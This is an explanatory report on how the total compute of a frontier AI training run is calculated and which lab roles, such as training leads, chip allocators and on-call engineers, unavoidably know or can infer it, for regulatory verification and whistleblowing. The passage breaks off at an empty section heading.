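# Which technical staff cannot avoid knowing the total scale of a frontier AI training run

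## What the total scale of a training run is and how it is calculated

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. For a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, developers run thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) together for weeks or months. The chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, in small steps. Most of this happens in pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text and other data. In a shorter second stage, post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Different teams plan the run, keep the machines going, prepare the data, save the results, test the model and report on it to regulators.

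The total scale of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Total FLOP counts the work done, so it is the same whether the run took a month or a year. FLOP per second, a similar-looking unit, measures a chip's speed. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), which is written for laboratory staff, describes two laws that tie duties to total FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with 10^26 FLOP.

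Rules that cap training, or require developers to report it, depend on somebody noticing when a total is false or missing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, separates two ways of cheating. A developer can declare a run but understate it, or not declare it at all. Verifiers start with outside evidence from chip sales, power use and cloud providers. Staff are another source, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblowing programmes and staff interviews among its six layers of verification. But staff can only contradict a false total if they know something about the true one. A technician who replaces network cables may know nothing about it, while the person who set the length of the run could hardly have avoided learning it. Telling such cases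 apart requires knowing which figures are used to calculate the total.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that updates the parameters of the finished model, in both pretraining and post-training, and excluding failed experiments, abandoned branches and data preparation. They would also exclude the computation used to generate synthetic training data, though they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists it among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities. Pretraining has usually taken most of the total, but its share varies. They cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its computation for the reasoning model R1 on post-training, so someone who knew only the pretraining figure would have underestimated the total by about a fifth.

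### Counting from the model

One way to get the total needs no knowledge of the hardware at all:

**total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. The program then measures the error in the model's prediction, and a backward pass calculates how each parameter should change to reduce it. This pass carries the error signal back through the layers and uses it to calculate a correction for each parameter. Each of these two steps takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add four. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens gives the total operations for the run.

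Developers sometimes freeze some of a model's parameters, keeping them fixed while the rest are trained. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter, because the chips still pass the error signal through it but no longer calculate a correction to it.

The formula counts only active parameters because each token in a mixture-of-experts model passes through only a few of many subnetworks. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the formula to a range of open models, including Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. With 17 trillion training tokens, the total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who knew only the total parameter count and used 400 billion would get 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times too high and above the European threshold, while the correct figure is below it.

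The formula is an approximation because it omits attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same text. Attention takes more computation as texts get longer, but for ordinary lengths the omission is small. Some versions of the formula use an 8 instead of a 6. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) cites a rule that training time is 8 × tokens × parameters, divided by the number of GPUs and the speed each one achieves. The two extra operations come from repeating the forward pass, because chips can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. A total calculated with the 8 can therefore be a third higher than one calculated with the 6 for the same model and data, so a verifier comparing two people's figures would want to know which they used.

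### Counting from the hardware

The other route ignores the model and looks at the machines:

**total FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × MFU**

Peak speed is the manufacturer's stated maximum under ideal conditions. For the H100, the chip used in many of the large runs of 2024, NVIDIA lists 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. Someone who doesn't know which format a run used can therefore misjudge its scale by a factor of two, even before any other errors.

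No run reaches its chips' peak computing speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for each other. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the peak that goes into useful training arithmetic, excluding repeated forward passes. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. The number of chips and the training time are often reported already multiplied together as GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip reserved for one hour.

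A non-specialist can work out MFU from the speed at which the run processes its data. When Meta described its first large LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters, it reported that each of 2,048 GPUs processed around 380 tokens per second. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* derives an MFU of 49.46% from that figure. The run's length also follows from that speed, since 2,048 GPUs would need about 21 days to process the 1.4 trillion tokens that Meta also reported. Throughput connects the two formulas because multiplying it by the run's duration gives the token count. Someone who can watch a run's speed for its whole duration therefore has enough information to calculate the token count, even if nobody showed it to them.

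In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) offers developers the same two methods, which it calls hardware-based and architecture-based. It accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A total therefore doesn't have to be exact to satisfy the law.

### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

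Few developers publish enough to apply both formulas to the same run. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, so that run is a good worked example even though newer models have long surpassed it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters, all active, and was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the European threshold and well under half of the Californian one.

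For the hardware count, Meta's model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a release, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Running constantly at their BF16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips would have done 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta reports an MFU between 38% and 43%, depending on the stage of training, which lowers the total to between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The 41% it reports for 16,384 chips and texts of ordinary length gives 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

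So the hardware count comes out nearly a fifth higher than the other. Two things explain most of the gap.

The simple formula gives a slightly low total, partly because it leaves out attention. NVIDIA puts the work for one 8,192-token sequence of this model at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP, or 2.65 × 10^12 per token. Six times the parameter count is 2.43 × 10^12, about 8% less. Erben and colleagues' more detailed count of the run, which allows for the roughly 5% of training that used very long texts, is 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

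The other part is idle time. GPU-hours count all the time a chip is reserved, which may include time when it does nothing. During one 54-day period, the Llama team recorded 466 job interruptions and reported that the share of time spent on useful training was "higher than 90%". The published MFU presumably covers only the time when training was running. Subtracting a tenth of the GPU-hours for downtime lowers the estimate from 4.5 × 10^25 to 4.05 × 10^25, which is almost exactly the detailed count.

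That match is closer than the precision of the inputs justifies. The 90% is a lower bound, the MFU varied between stages, and the model card gives a single training time that doesn't separate pretraining from post-training. The two methods usually agree less closely. For 23 models with enough published data, Erben and colleagues show that they differ by a factor of about 1.4, and cite earlier work in which the methods stayed within a factor of 2 of each other even when the estimator had to guess some inputs.

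### What partial figures give away

Hardly anyone on a large project sees all of these numbers together, so the table shows what a person can work out from a few of them. It covers the readings that appear most often in technical work and uses Llama 3.1 405B as the test case where its figures allow.

| What a person knows | What they must guess | How close they get to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and tokens | Nothing | 3.8 × 10^25, a few per cent low because the formula omits attention |
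| GPU-hours, chip model, number format and MFU | Nothing | 4.5 × 10^25, roughly 10% above the detailed count until downtime comes off |
| Active parameters, step count and batch size at every stage | Nothing | The same as with parameters and tokens |
| Active parameters, step count and final batch size | Earlier batch sizes | About 18% too high |
| Chip count, chip model, number format and duration | MFU | At worst twice the true total, or a third below it |
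| Chip count, chip model and number format | Duration and MFU | Anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Power draw and duration | Chips' share of the power, chip model, number format, MFU | Perhaps a factor of 2 to 3, more if the chip model is a bad guess |
| Active parameters only | Tokens | Half the true total for this run; more than 200 times too low for some small models |
| Tokens only | Active parameters | Wrong by a factor of 50 between two Llama models |
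| Duration only | Chip count, chip model, MFU | A factor of 50 or so from the chip count alone |
| Step count only, or batch size only | Nearly everything | No estimate |

The parameter formula needs both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, and neither is much use alone. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and its successor Chinchilla only 70 billion, but Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) therefore puts the two runs within a few per cent of each other, at 5.5 and 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. People who know only the parameter count often estimate the tokens with a rule of thumb from that period, 20 tokens per parameter. For Llama 3.1 405B the rule gives 8.1 trillion tokens, about half the real number. For smaller models it no longer works. *UberWeb* lists Qwen3-8B as trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500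 per parameter, which is 225 times what the rule predicts. The ratio has ranged from about 1 (Gopher) to about 21,000 (the smallest Qwen3 model in the same list).

Knowing the number of tokens without the number of parameters is also not enough to calculate a training run's scale. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters were both trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. A data engineer who had prepared that corpus and knew its exact size could not have told from the corpus which model it was for.

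A run's step count can be used to estimate how many tokens it processed. A step is one update of the parameters, made after the chips have processed one batch of tokens, so the number of steps times the batch size gives the number of tokens. But the batch size can change during a run. Meta started Llama 3.1 405B with 4 million tokens per step, went to 8 million after 252 million tokens, and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. On those figures the run took about 1.15 million steps. Somebody who joined late, saw the final step number and multiplied it by 16 million would get 18.5 trillion tokens, which is 18% too many but still within the Commission's margin.

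The training program prints the step number, so nobody has to ask for it. NVIDIA's instructions for timing this same model reproduce the program's progress line, which also shows the seconds per step and the number of samples processed so far. In the example, 50 steps have used 12,600 samples of 8,192 tokens each, or about 103 million tokens. Someone who reads such a line at the end of a real run and knows the sequence length can calculate the total number of tokens, and then needs only the parameter count to work out the run's total scale.

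In the hardware-based calculation, the most uncertain input is usually MFU. A guess of 40%, the middle of the usual 20–60% range, is at worst double the true value or a third below it. Duration is easier to estimate, since Erben and colleagues put most recent large runs at two to four months. A chip count alone is therefore enough for a rough estimate. With 16,384 H100s calculating in BF16, the shortest and least efficient run in those ranges comes to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the longest and most efficient to 1.0 × 10^26. This interval is too wide to give the total, but all of it lies above the European threshold. Someone who knew only that 16,384 of these chips had worked on one training run for at least two months could tell that a declaration of 8 × 10^24 FLOP was very probably false.

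The calculation needs the number of chips used in the run, which can be smaller than the number in the cluster. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, but the pretraining run used at most about 16,000. A network engineer who knew only the cluster's size would have overstated the run's scale by about half. Knowing the duration without the chip count is almost useless, because the runs and clusters that Erben and colleagues mention range from 2,048 chips for DeepSeek-V3 to 100,000 at xAI's Memphis site.

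Power draw is an indirect measure of a run's scale. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 16,384 of them draw up to about 11.5 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes swings of tens of megawatts across the data centre when all the chips started, stopped or waited at once, so whoever watches the meter can see when a job begins and ends. Converting power draw to FLOP takes several guesses in a row. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters to check whether a site's declared uses add up to its total computing, but they list predicting a known workload's efficiency and power signature as an open research problem.

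People do mix these readings up, even with the documents in front of them. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Meta had pretrained Llama 3.1 405B for over 54 days, on 16.55 trillion tokens, using 39.3 million GPU-hours. The 54 days were only the period for which the Llama team had tabulated interruptions. The 16.55 trillion tokens were the amount Meta had calculated as optimal for its compute budget, using a scaling law, which is a curve fitted to small runs. The real run used 15.6 trillion. The 39.3 million GPU-hours covered three models, and this one used 30.84 million of them. The mistake is detectable because the reported numbers are inconsistent. Running 16,384 chips for 54 days takes 21 million GPU-hours, a little over half of the reported total. A verifier can use the same check on an honest but confused witness or a dishonest declaration, provided that it has more figures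 than the calculation requires.

### Three levels of knowledge, and when knowledge is unavoidable

"Knows the total" can refer to three levels of knowledge, and a list of roles that mixes them will be too long or too short, depending on the intended level.

- A person **sees** the total when it stands in front of them in the course of the job, in a document or on a screen that they have to use. It may be there as a FLOP figure or as a complete set of inputs, such as the parameter count next to the token budget (the number of tokens planned for the run).
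- A person **can work out** the total when the job supplies the pieces separately and they would have to put them together, with perhaps one guess along the way. A factor of 2 is a fair limit for this, since that is how far the two standard methods can disagree when honest people use them with incomplete data.
- A person **understands the purpose** when they know what the run is for: that these chips are training a new frontier model, say, and are not serving customers or working through thousands of small experiments.

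Staff who saw the total are a stronger source than staff who could have worked it out, because their number is better and they can remember it. The others may never have done the calculation, so an interviewer would have to ask them for the components and multiply them.

Understanding the purpose of a run is separate from both. An engineer may see every figure in the configuration of a code-named job and not know what the model will do, while a researcher who designs the model's safety tests may understand its purpose without knowing the scale. Erben and colleagues similarly treat a workload's type and its magnitude as different pieces of information, requiring different data, when they ask what cloud providers could tell a regulator. This matters for the two ways of cheating, because a witness needs the number to contradict an understated total, but to report an undeclared run they must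 first realise that it was the sort of run that should have been declared.

All three levels describe what people happen to know, and in a company with open internal documents, nearly everyone could have that knowledge. A developer with something to hide would close the documents, so the knowledge that matters is what it could not withhold without damaging the work. The test is whether a person's work would fail or get clearly worse without the figure. If it would, the knowledge is unavoidable for that role. Otherwise, the person knows the figure by custom or convenience, and the company can stop sharing it.

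Two jobs from the Llama run show how the test divides people. One was writing the schedule for the learning rate, the setting that controls how large each correction to the parameters is. Meta's schedule raised the rate over the first 8,000 steps and then lowered it along a curve over 1,200,000 steps. Whoever writes such a schedule has to know the planned length of the run, because the curve needs an end point. The other job was dividing the model among the chips so that each part fitted into memory and the chips spent little time waiting. That work requires the size of the model, the number of chips and the batch size. It doesn't require the token budget, because a good division stays good throughout the run. The person who does it has half of the parameter formula and half of the hardware formula, and could complete either with one more figure.

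The test applies to complete sets of figures, not single ones, because some figures can be calculated from others. There's no point in hiding the FLOP count from a person who must have both the parameter and token counts, and hiding the token count does little if they have the step count and the batch sizes. The test also has to treat a figure as avoidable if a less revealing substitute would be enough. An engineer who wants to know how far along a run is may ask for the current and final step numbers, but a progress bar showing 62% would often be enough and reveals much less.

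Reasonable people will disagree about what counts as "clearly worse." With 16,384 chips reserved, every hour of delay wastes 16,384 GPU-hours, so a restriction that slows an engineer's search for faults can be very expensive without making the job impossible. For some roles, the answer therefore depends on how much the developer is willing to lose. A developer determined to conceal a run might accept the loss, but one that only wanted to be discreet would not.

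## Planning the run: training leads and scaling-law researchers

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that developers often know in advance how many chips they can use and for how long, and that they can typically train a large model only once. The planners then choose the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, the batch size (the number of tokens per step) and the learning rate. They can't compare several full-sized versions, so they train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size of the planned run.

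Several people share this work, and some of them could do their part without knowing how large the planned run is.

### Predicting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a simple example. The model is old now, but the procedure shows clearly where the total comes in. The researchers used the curve

**L(C) = aC^b + c**

where C is the total compute of a run and L is its final loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer spent. The constants a and b describe how the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, so b is negative. The work went as follows:

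1. The researchers trained a series of smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, none of them with more than 1/10,000 of its compute.
2. They measured each model's final loss on the same test text, which was code from OpenAI's internal codebase that the training data did not include.
3. They looked for the values of a, b and c that brought the curve closest to those measurements.
4. Shortly after the GPT-4 run had started, they substituted its planned compute for C and recorded the predicted loss, without using any results from the run itself.
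5. When the run had finished, they compared its loss with the prediction, which turned out to be very accurate.

The total is needed only when somebody substitutes GPT-4's compute for C. A scaling-law researcher could train the small models, fit the curve, and give a, b and c to the training lead, who would do the substitution. OpenAI withheld the total from its readers in a similar way. Its report omits the training compute and the model's size, and the published plot gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the prediction was good without learning how big the run was.

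The people who trained the small models could work out the total from the same plot. If one of them knows that a small run took 10^20 FLOP and finds it on the axis at 1/100,000, the large run must have taken 10^25 FLOP. To keep the total from these researchers, a lead would have to get the curve from them in ordinary FLOP and make the prediction without them.

The final loss would also have to stay secret, because anyone who has the curve can solve it for C:

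**C = ((L − c) / a)^(1/b)**

This calculation is sensitive to small errors. If b were −0.1, for example, an error of 7% in L − c would change the estimate of C by a factor of 2. But OpenAI's prediction was accurate, so a researcher who had fitted that curve and later saw GPT-4's loss on the same test text could probably have worked out the total. A researcher who fitted the curve but never saw that loss could have avoided knowing it.

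### Choosing the size of Llama 3.1 405B

OpenAI's curve predicts how good a model will be for a given amount of compute, but it doesn't show how to divide that compute between parameters and tokens. Meta's planners had to decide this for Llama 3.1 405B, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how they did it.

They picked a range of small compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of different sizes, between 40 million and 16 billion parameters overall, and gave the smaller ones more tokens so that every model used the same compute. A model that is too small for its budget can't learn enough from all that text, and one that is too large sees too little text. The loss is therefore lowest somewhere in between. The planners fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, took its lowest point as the best model for that budget, and plotted the number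 of tokens these best models had used. The points lay close to a power law:

**tokens = 0.29 × C^0.53**

When the planners extended the law to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the largest experiment, they got a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The parabolas had flattened as the compute budgets grew, so a slightly different split between parameters and tokens would barely affect performance, and the planners settled on 405 billion parameters.

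Here too, somebody could have done the experiments and found the scaling law without knowing the compute budget, but they would have needed the budget to get from the law to 402 billion parameters. Meta could have kept the total from both the model's designers and the data team by telling the designers only the parameter count and the data team only the token count. Whoever decided what to tell each group would still have known both counts, and therefore the total.

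The law is of limited use to an outsider. With the published coefficients, a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens, a third fewer than Meta used. Over such a long extrapolation, changing the exponent from 0.53 to 0.54 adds 80% to the token count, so remembering the law's coefficients to two digits provides poor evidence of a plan.

### How far the 20-token rule misses

Hoffmann and colleagues had used the same method two years earlier, on more than 400 models, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. In their estimates, a 10-billion-parameter model should see about 205 billion tokens and a 1-trillion-parameter model about 21 trillion. That result is the source of the 20-token rule, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates. Under the rule, a planned parameter count N is enough to calculate the total:

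**total FLOP = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²**

For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 49 billion active parameters. The rule implies 0.98 trillion training tokens and a total of 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens, or 673 per active parameter. The same formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for that many tokens, 34 times as much. This total, which excludes attention and post-training, is just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

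The rule gives inaccurate estimates because it finds the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards, which most developers also consider. A smaller model costs less each time somebody uses it, so it can be worth training one for much longer than the rule suggests. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in openly released models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that developers had trained recent models on about 20 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends. The table applies the formula to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, four models in an Epoch AI dataset, and a Russian model that Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes.

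| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Total under the 20-token rule (FLOP) | Total from the tokens used (FLOP) | Rule too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 20 |
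| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 34 |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B (2026) | 3 billion | 17.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 290 |

An architecture researcher who knows only the size of a planned model can't work out the total scale of its training run, even with textbook knowledge. In 2022, a guess based on model size might have been close.

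### Setting the learning rate and batch size

The token budget also affects the choice of learning rate, which a manager drawing up access rules might overlook. The best learning rate is lower for larger models (Meta used a peak rate of 3 × 10^-4 for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 8 × 10^-5 for the largest) and for longer runs.

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that builds coding models, gives an explicit law:

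**learning rate = 10^4.488 × N^−0.4639 × D^−0.2661**

N is the number of active parameters and D is the total token budget. The researchers fitted the law to models with 0.3 to 2.2 billion active parameters, trained on 30 to 480 billion tokens with 8 million tokens per step. For another batch size, they multiplied the result by the square root of the ratio between the two batch sizes. For Laguna XS.2, with 3 billion active parameters and 24 million tokens per step, the law predicted about 5.5 × 10^-4, and they used 5 × 10^-4 to be safe.

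N and D are the inputs to the parameter formula, so anyone who applies this law to the real run knows its total scale. The researchers who fit the law need only the small runs. They could not have guessed the target from the size of their experiments, because the ratio between the two varies widely. Poolside's largest experiment used roughly 1/90 of the compute of the final run, compared with 1/3,800 for Llama and at most 1/10,000 for GPT-4.

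The law can also be used to infer the token count, D, from the learning rate. Poolside discloses only that it trained both Laguna models on more than 30 trillion tokens. The predicted learning rate gives a D of 31 trillion. The run's actual rate was 9% lower, which raises the implied token count by 43%, to 44 trillion. That is still within a factor of 2. An engineer who has the law, the parameter count, the batch size and the learning rate can therefore work out the run's total without seeing its token budget.

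The person who sets the learning rate could probably work from a vaguer token budget, since the best rate changes slowly with the number of tokens. In Poolside's law, doubling the tokens lowers the best rate by 17%. The drop is 16% in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), 20% in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), and 22% in the law that Zhou, Xing and colleagues fitted in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). A lead could say "somewhere around 30 trillion" and get a usable setting back. But that rough figure is also good enough for working out the run's total scale, so the vagueness would conceal very little.

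One method might let researchers choose training settings without knowing the token budget. They search for the best settings on a small proxy model and rescale them by fixed rules, which in the original version depended only on the model's width. Zhou and colleagues compared their fitted law with an extended version of this method that also adjusts for the number of tokens. They trained models of 4 and 12 billion total parameters on 500 billion tokens, and the fitted law gave significantly better models at both sizes. If that result holds for larger runs, researchers who did without the token budget would produce clearly worse models. That is far from certain, because the 12-billion-parameter run took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of the compute used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the leading companies rarely publish how they set their own learning rates.

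Meta's learning-rate schedule for Llama 3.1 405B required the planned number of steps from the start. Zhou and colleagues explain that many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and can begin the final reduction whenever they like. An engineer could start such a run without knowing when it will end. Poolside used such a schedule but still set the learning rate from the total token budget. It also reserved the last 30% of the steps for the reduction, so somebody had to know when the first 70% were over.

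Planners also need to know something about the cluster to choose a batch size. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* predicts a best batch of only 1.6 million tokens, which may be too small to keep modern chips busy. In that case, planners choose a bigger batch and adjust the learning rate to it. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a law that explicitly splits the token budget into steps and batch size. *ArchSpace* (2026) measures model size in training FLOP per token, so a researcher who applies its law to a planned run can get the total compute by multiplying that input by the number of tokens.

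### Why the training lead has to know

Plans also go wrong once the run is under way. Yandex found that the settings its scaling laws predicted made the model's activations, the intermediate values passed between its layers, grow unstably, so it added a separate mechanism to control the growth. DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in the loss. Returning to an earlier saved state helped for a while, but the jumps kept coming back until the engineers changed the training method.

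In such cases somebody has to decide whether the run is broken, the prediction was wrong or the loss is normal for that stage. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a run whose learning rate is still high has a worse loss than a run that was planned to finish after the same number of tokens. A 30-trillion-token run at its halfway point should therefore have a worse loss than a finished 15-trillion-token run of the same model. Someone who didn't know the planned length could mistake that normal difference for a sign that the run was failing.

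An engineer monitoring the run could notice a problem using only a chart of the expected range of the loss at each step. The person who calculates that range needs to know the model's size and the run's planned length, and so does the person who decides whether to continue, change the settings or stop.

That second person is normally the training lead, who also receives the compute budget and approves the split between parameters and tokens. It's hard to see how a developer could keep the total from this role. Giving the parameters to one person and the tokens to another doesn't work, because with a fixed budget, raising one means lowering the other. A lead who didn't know the total could pass on instructions but couldn't make the decisions, and whoever wrote the instructions would be the real lead. The lead's knowledge is unavoidable by the test of whether the work would fail without the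 figure, and the lead sees the total directly.

It is less certain that the rest of the lead's team must know the total. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* is for a team that trains the company's production models. Its engineers shorten the time per step, build the monitoring dashboards, debug everything from hardware to training dynamics and help coordinate launches. The advertisement doesn't list the figures they see, but anyone who does all of this would come across the model's size, the batch size and the step count, which are enough to work out the total. A company could divide the job more narrowly, but it would then lack people who can trace a fault through every layer of the system during a launch. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* describes a role with less need to know the total. This researcher designs new model architectures and scales them up,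 which requires knowing the model's size but not obviously the length of the final run.

Many more people may know the total than need to. Poolside keeps the configuration of every run as code in a single repository, and its researchers can look up the full history of one another's work. Poolside says this way of working let it build Laguna XS.2 in five weeks. A developer that wanted to hide a run could restrict access to its repository. It would work more slowly, but the run could still go ahead.

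### What the people who allocate chips see

Someone also has to decide which project gets the chips. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told taekim that OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about this decision. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI budgeted compute at quarterly meetings and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between meetings. Anthropic has advertised for a senior capacity planner to keep plans for future models in line with available capacity and maintain weekly forecasts.

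Allocators need to know the number of chips, the type of chip and the dates to do their work, but not the parameter count or the token budget. This gives them every input to the hardware formula except MFU and the number format. For Llama 3.1 405B, an allocator who knew the GPU-hours and the number format would have estimated between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP across the usual range of MFU. So an allocator who knows the number format can generally work out the total compute of a single run to within a factor of about 2.

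That holds only if the reservation is for a single run. A research team's quarterly budget also covers small experiments, failed attempts and abandoned branches, which Erben and colleagues would leave out of the total. And a run that lasts two to four months can easily span two quarters. An executive who attends the budget meetings may therefore know only an upper limit, while the planner who books the chips for a particular job knows much more.

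A developer can't hide from its own planners that 16,384 chips will be unavailable to everyone else for the next two months, even if the booking uses a code name and the planners don't know what the model is for.

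## Keeping the run going: runtime, on-call, network and data-centre engineers

Once the planners have booked the chips, other staff start the run and keep it going for weeks or months. Runtime engineers write and operate the software that launches a program on every chip and coordinates the programs. On-call engineers take turns answering alerts and restarting the run when it fails. Network engineers maintain the links between machines, and data-centre staff maintain the machines, the power supply and the cooling. None of them has to read the planners' documents, but many can work out the run's total scale from what they see on the job.

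### Why a large job reveals its size

Developers usually train large models synchronously, so all the chips work on the same step. Each chip does its share of the arithmetic, the chips exchange results, and every copy of the model receives the same update. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished. When a chip fails, the rest wait for results that never arrive, and the whole job has to restart from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

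The communication software gives each chip a number, called its rank, which serves as its address when chips exchange results. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, explains that this software typically needs the full list of members before it can start. The program that assigns the machines also needs to know how many the job requires. On the 504-GPU cluster in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a job that requests 60 servers gets all 60 at once or none, because a job with only some of its machines would lock up during start-up. Whoever launches a synchronous run therefore has to enter its exact size.

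Even without the launch command, an engineer can often infer the chip count. Ranks usually start from zero, so an error on rank 16,000 means that the job has at least 16,001 chips. If faults struck at random, the highest rank among k faulty chips would on average be about k/(k+1) of the total, or 90% for nine faults. Real faults are less evenly spread. On Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a job had to do without a server. Start-up time is another clue. At Meta, opening all the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

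The training log also shows the step number and the time per step. Even an engineer who joined last week can multiply them to find how long the run has spent training. The result will be somewhat off if the time per step has changed, as it does when the batch grows or the texts get longer. Multiplying the training time by the chip count gives chip-seconds, and the engineer then needs only the chip's peak speed and the MFU to use the hardware formula.

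Some dashboards also show the MFU. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system that records it throughout the run, because a sudden fall is a sign of a fault. Anyone who watches that display and knows the chip count and chip model can calculate the total without having to guess the MFU. ByteDance could withhold the absolute figure from most of them with little loss, because a chart that shows MFU only as a multiple of its lowest value, like those in the paper, shows a fall just as well.

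### A worked example with 98,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues had one chance to test their software at full scale, when they briefly trained a model with several trillion parameters on about 98,000 H100s in four data-centre buildings. A normal step took about 20 seconds. We assume that a real run of this size would last 100 days with an MFU of 40%.

On the last day, an on-call engineer would see a step number of about 432,000 and could calculate:

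432,000 steps × 20 seconds = 8.64 million seconds = 100 days

98,000 chips × 8.64 million seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.40 = 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP

This is more than three times the Californian threshold. An engineer who didn't know the MFU could try the usual range of 20% to 60%, which gives 1.7 to 5.0 × 10^26, and would still know the run was over the threshold. In the actual test, each GPU reached about 450 trillion operations per second, or 45.5% of its BF16 peak. At that speed the total would be 3.8 × 10^26.

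The engineer could learn that the run had passed a regulatory threshold well before it ended. At an MFU of 40%, the run would pass the European threshold after three days and the Californian one after a month. It would use 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a week, so someone who had been on call for only that week could contradict any declaration of a lower total.

Calendar dates are less reliable than step numbers for estimating a run's total compute because they include time when the chips were waiting. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that with about 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs every 18 minutes and a full restart takes 10, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Their new method restarts only the affected part of the job and raises that share to 80%. In 100 calendar days, the run in the example would complete about 190,000 steps with the old method or 346,000 with the new one, for a total of 1.5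 or 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Step numbers exclude the waiting, though the chips may have to repeat some steps after a restart.

### Why the number of alerts is a poor guide

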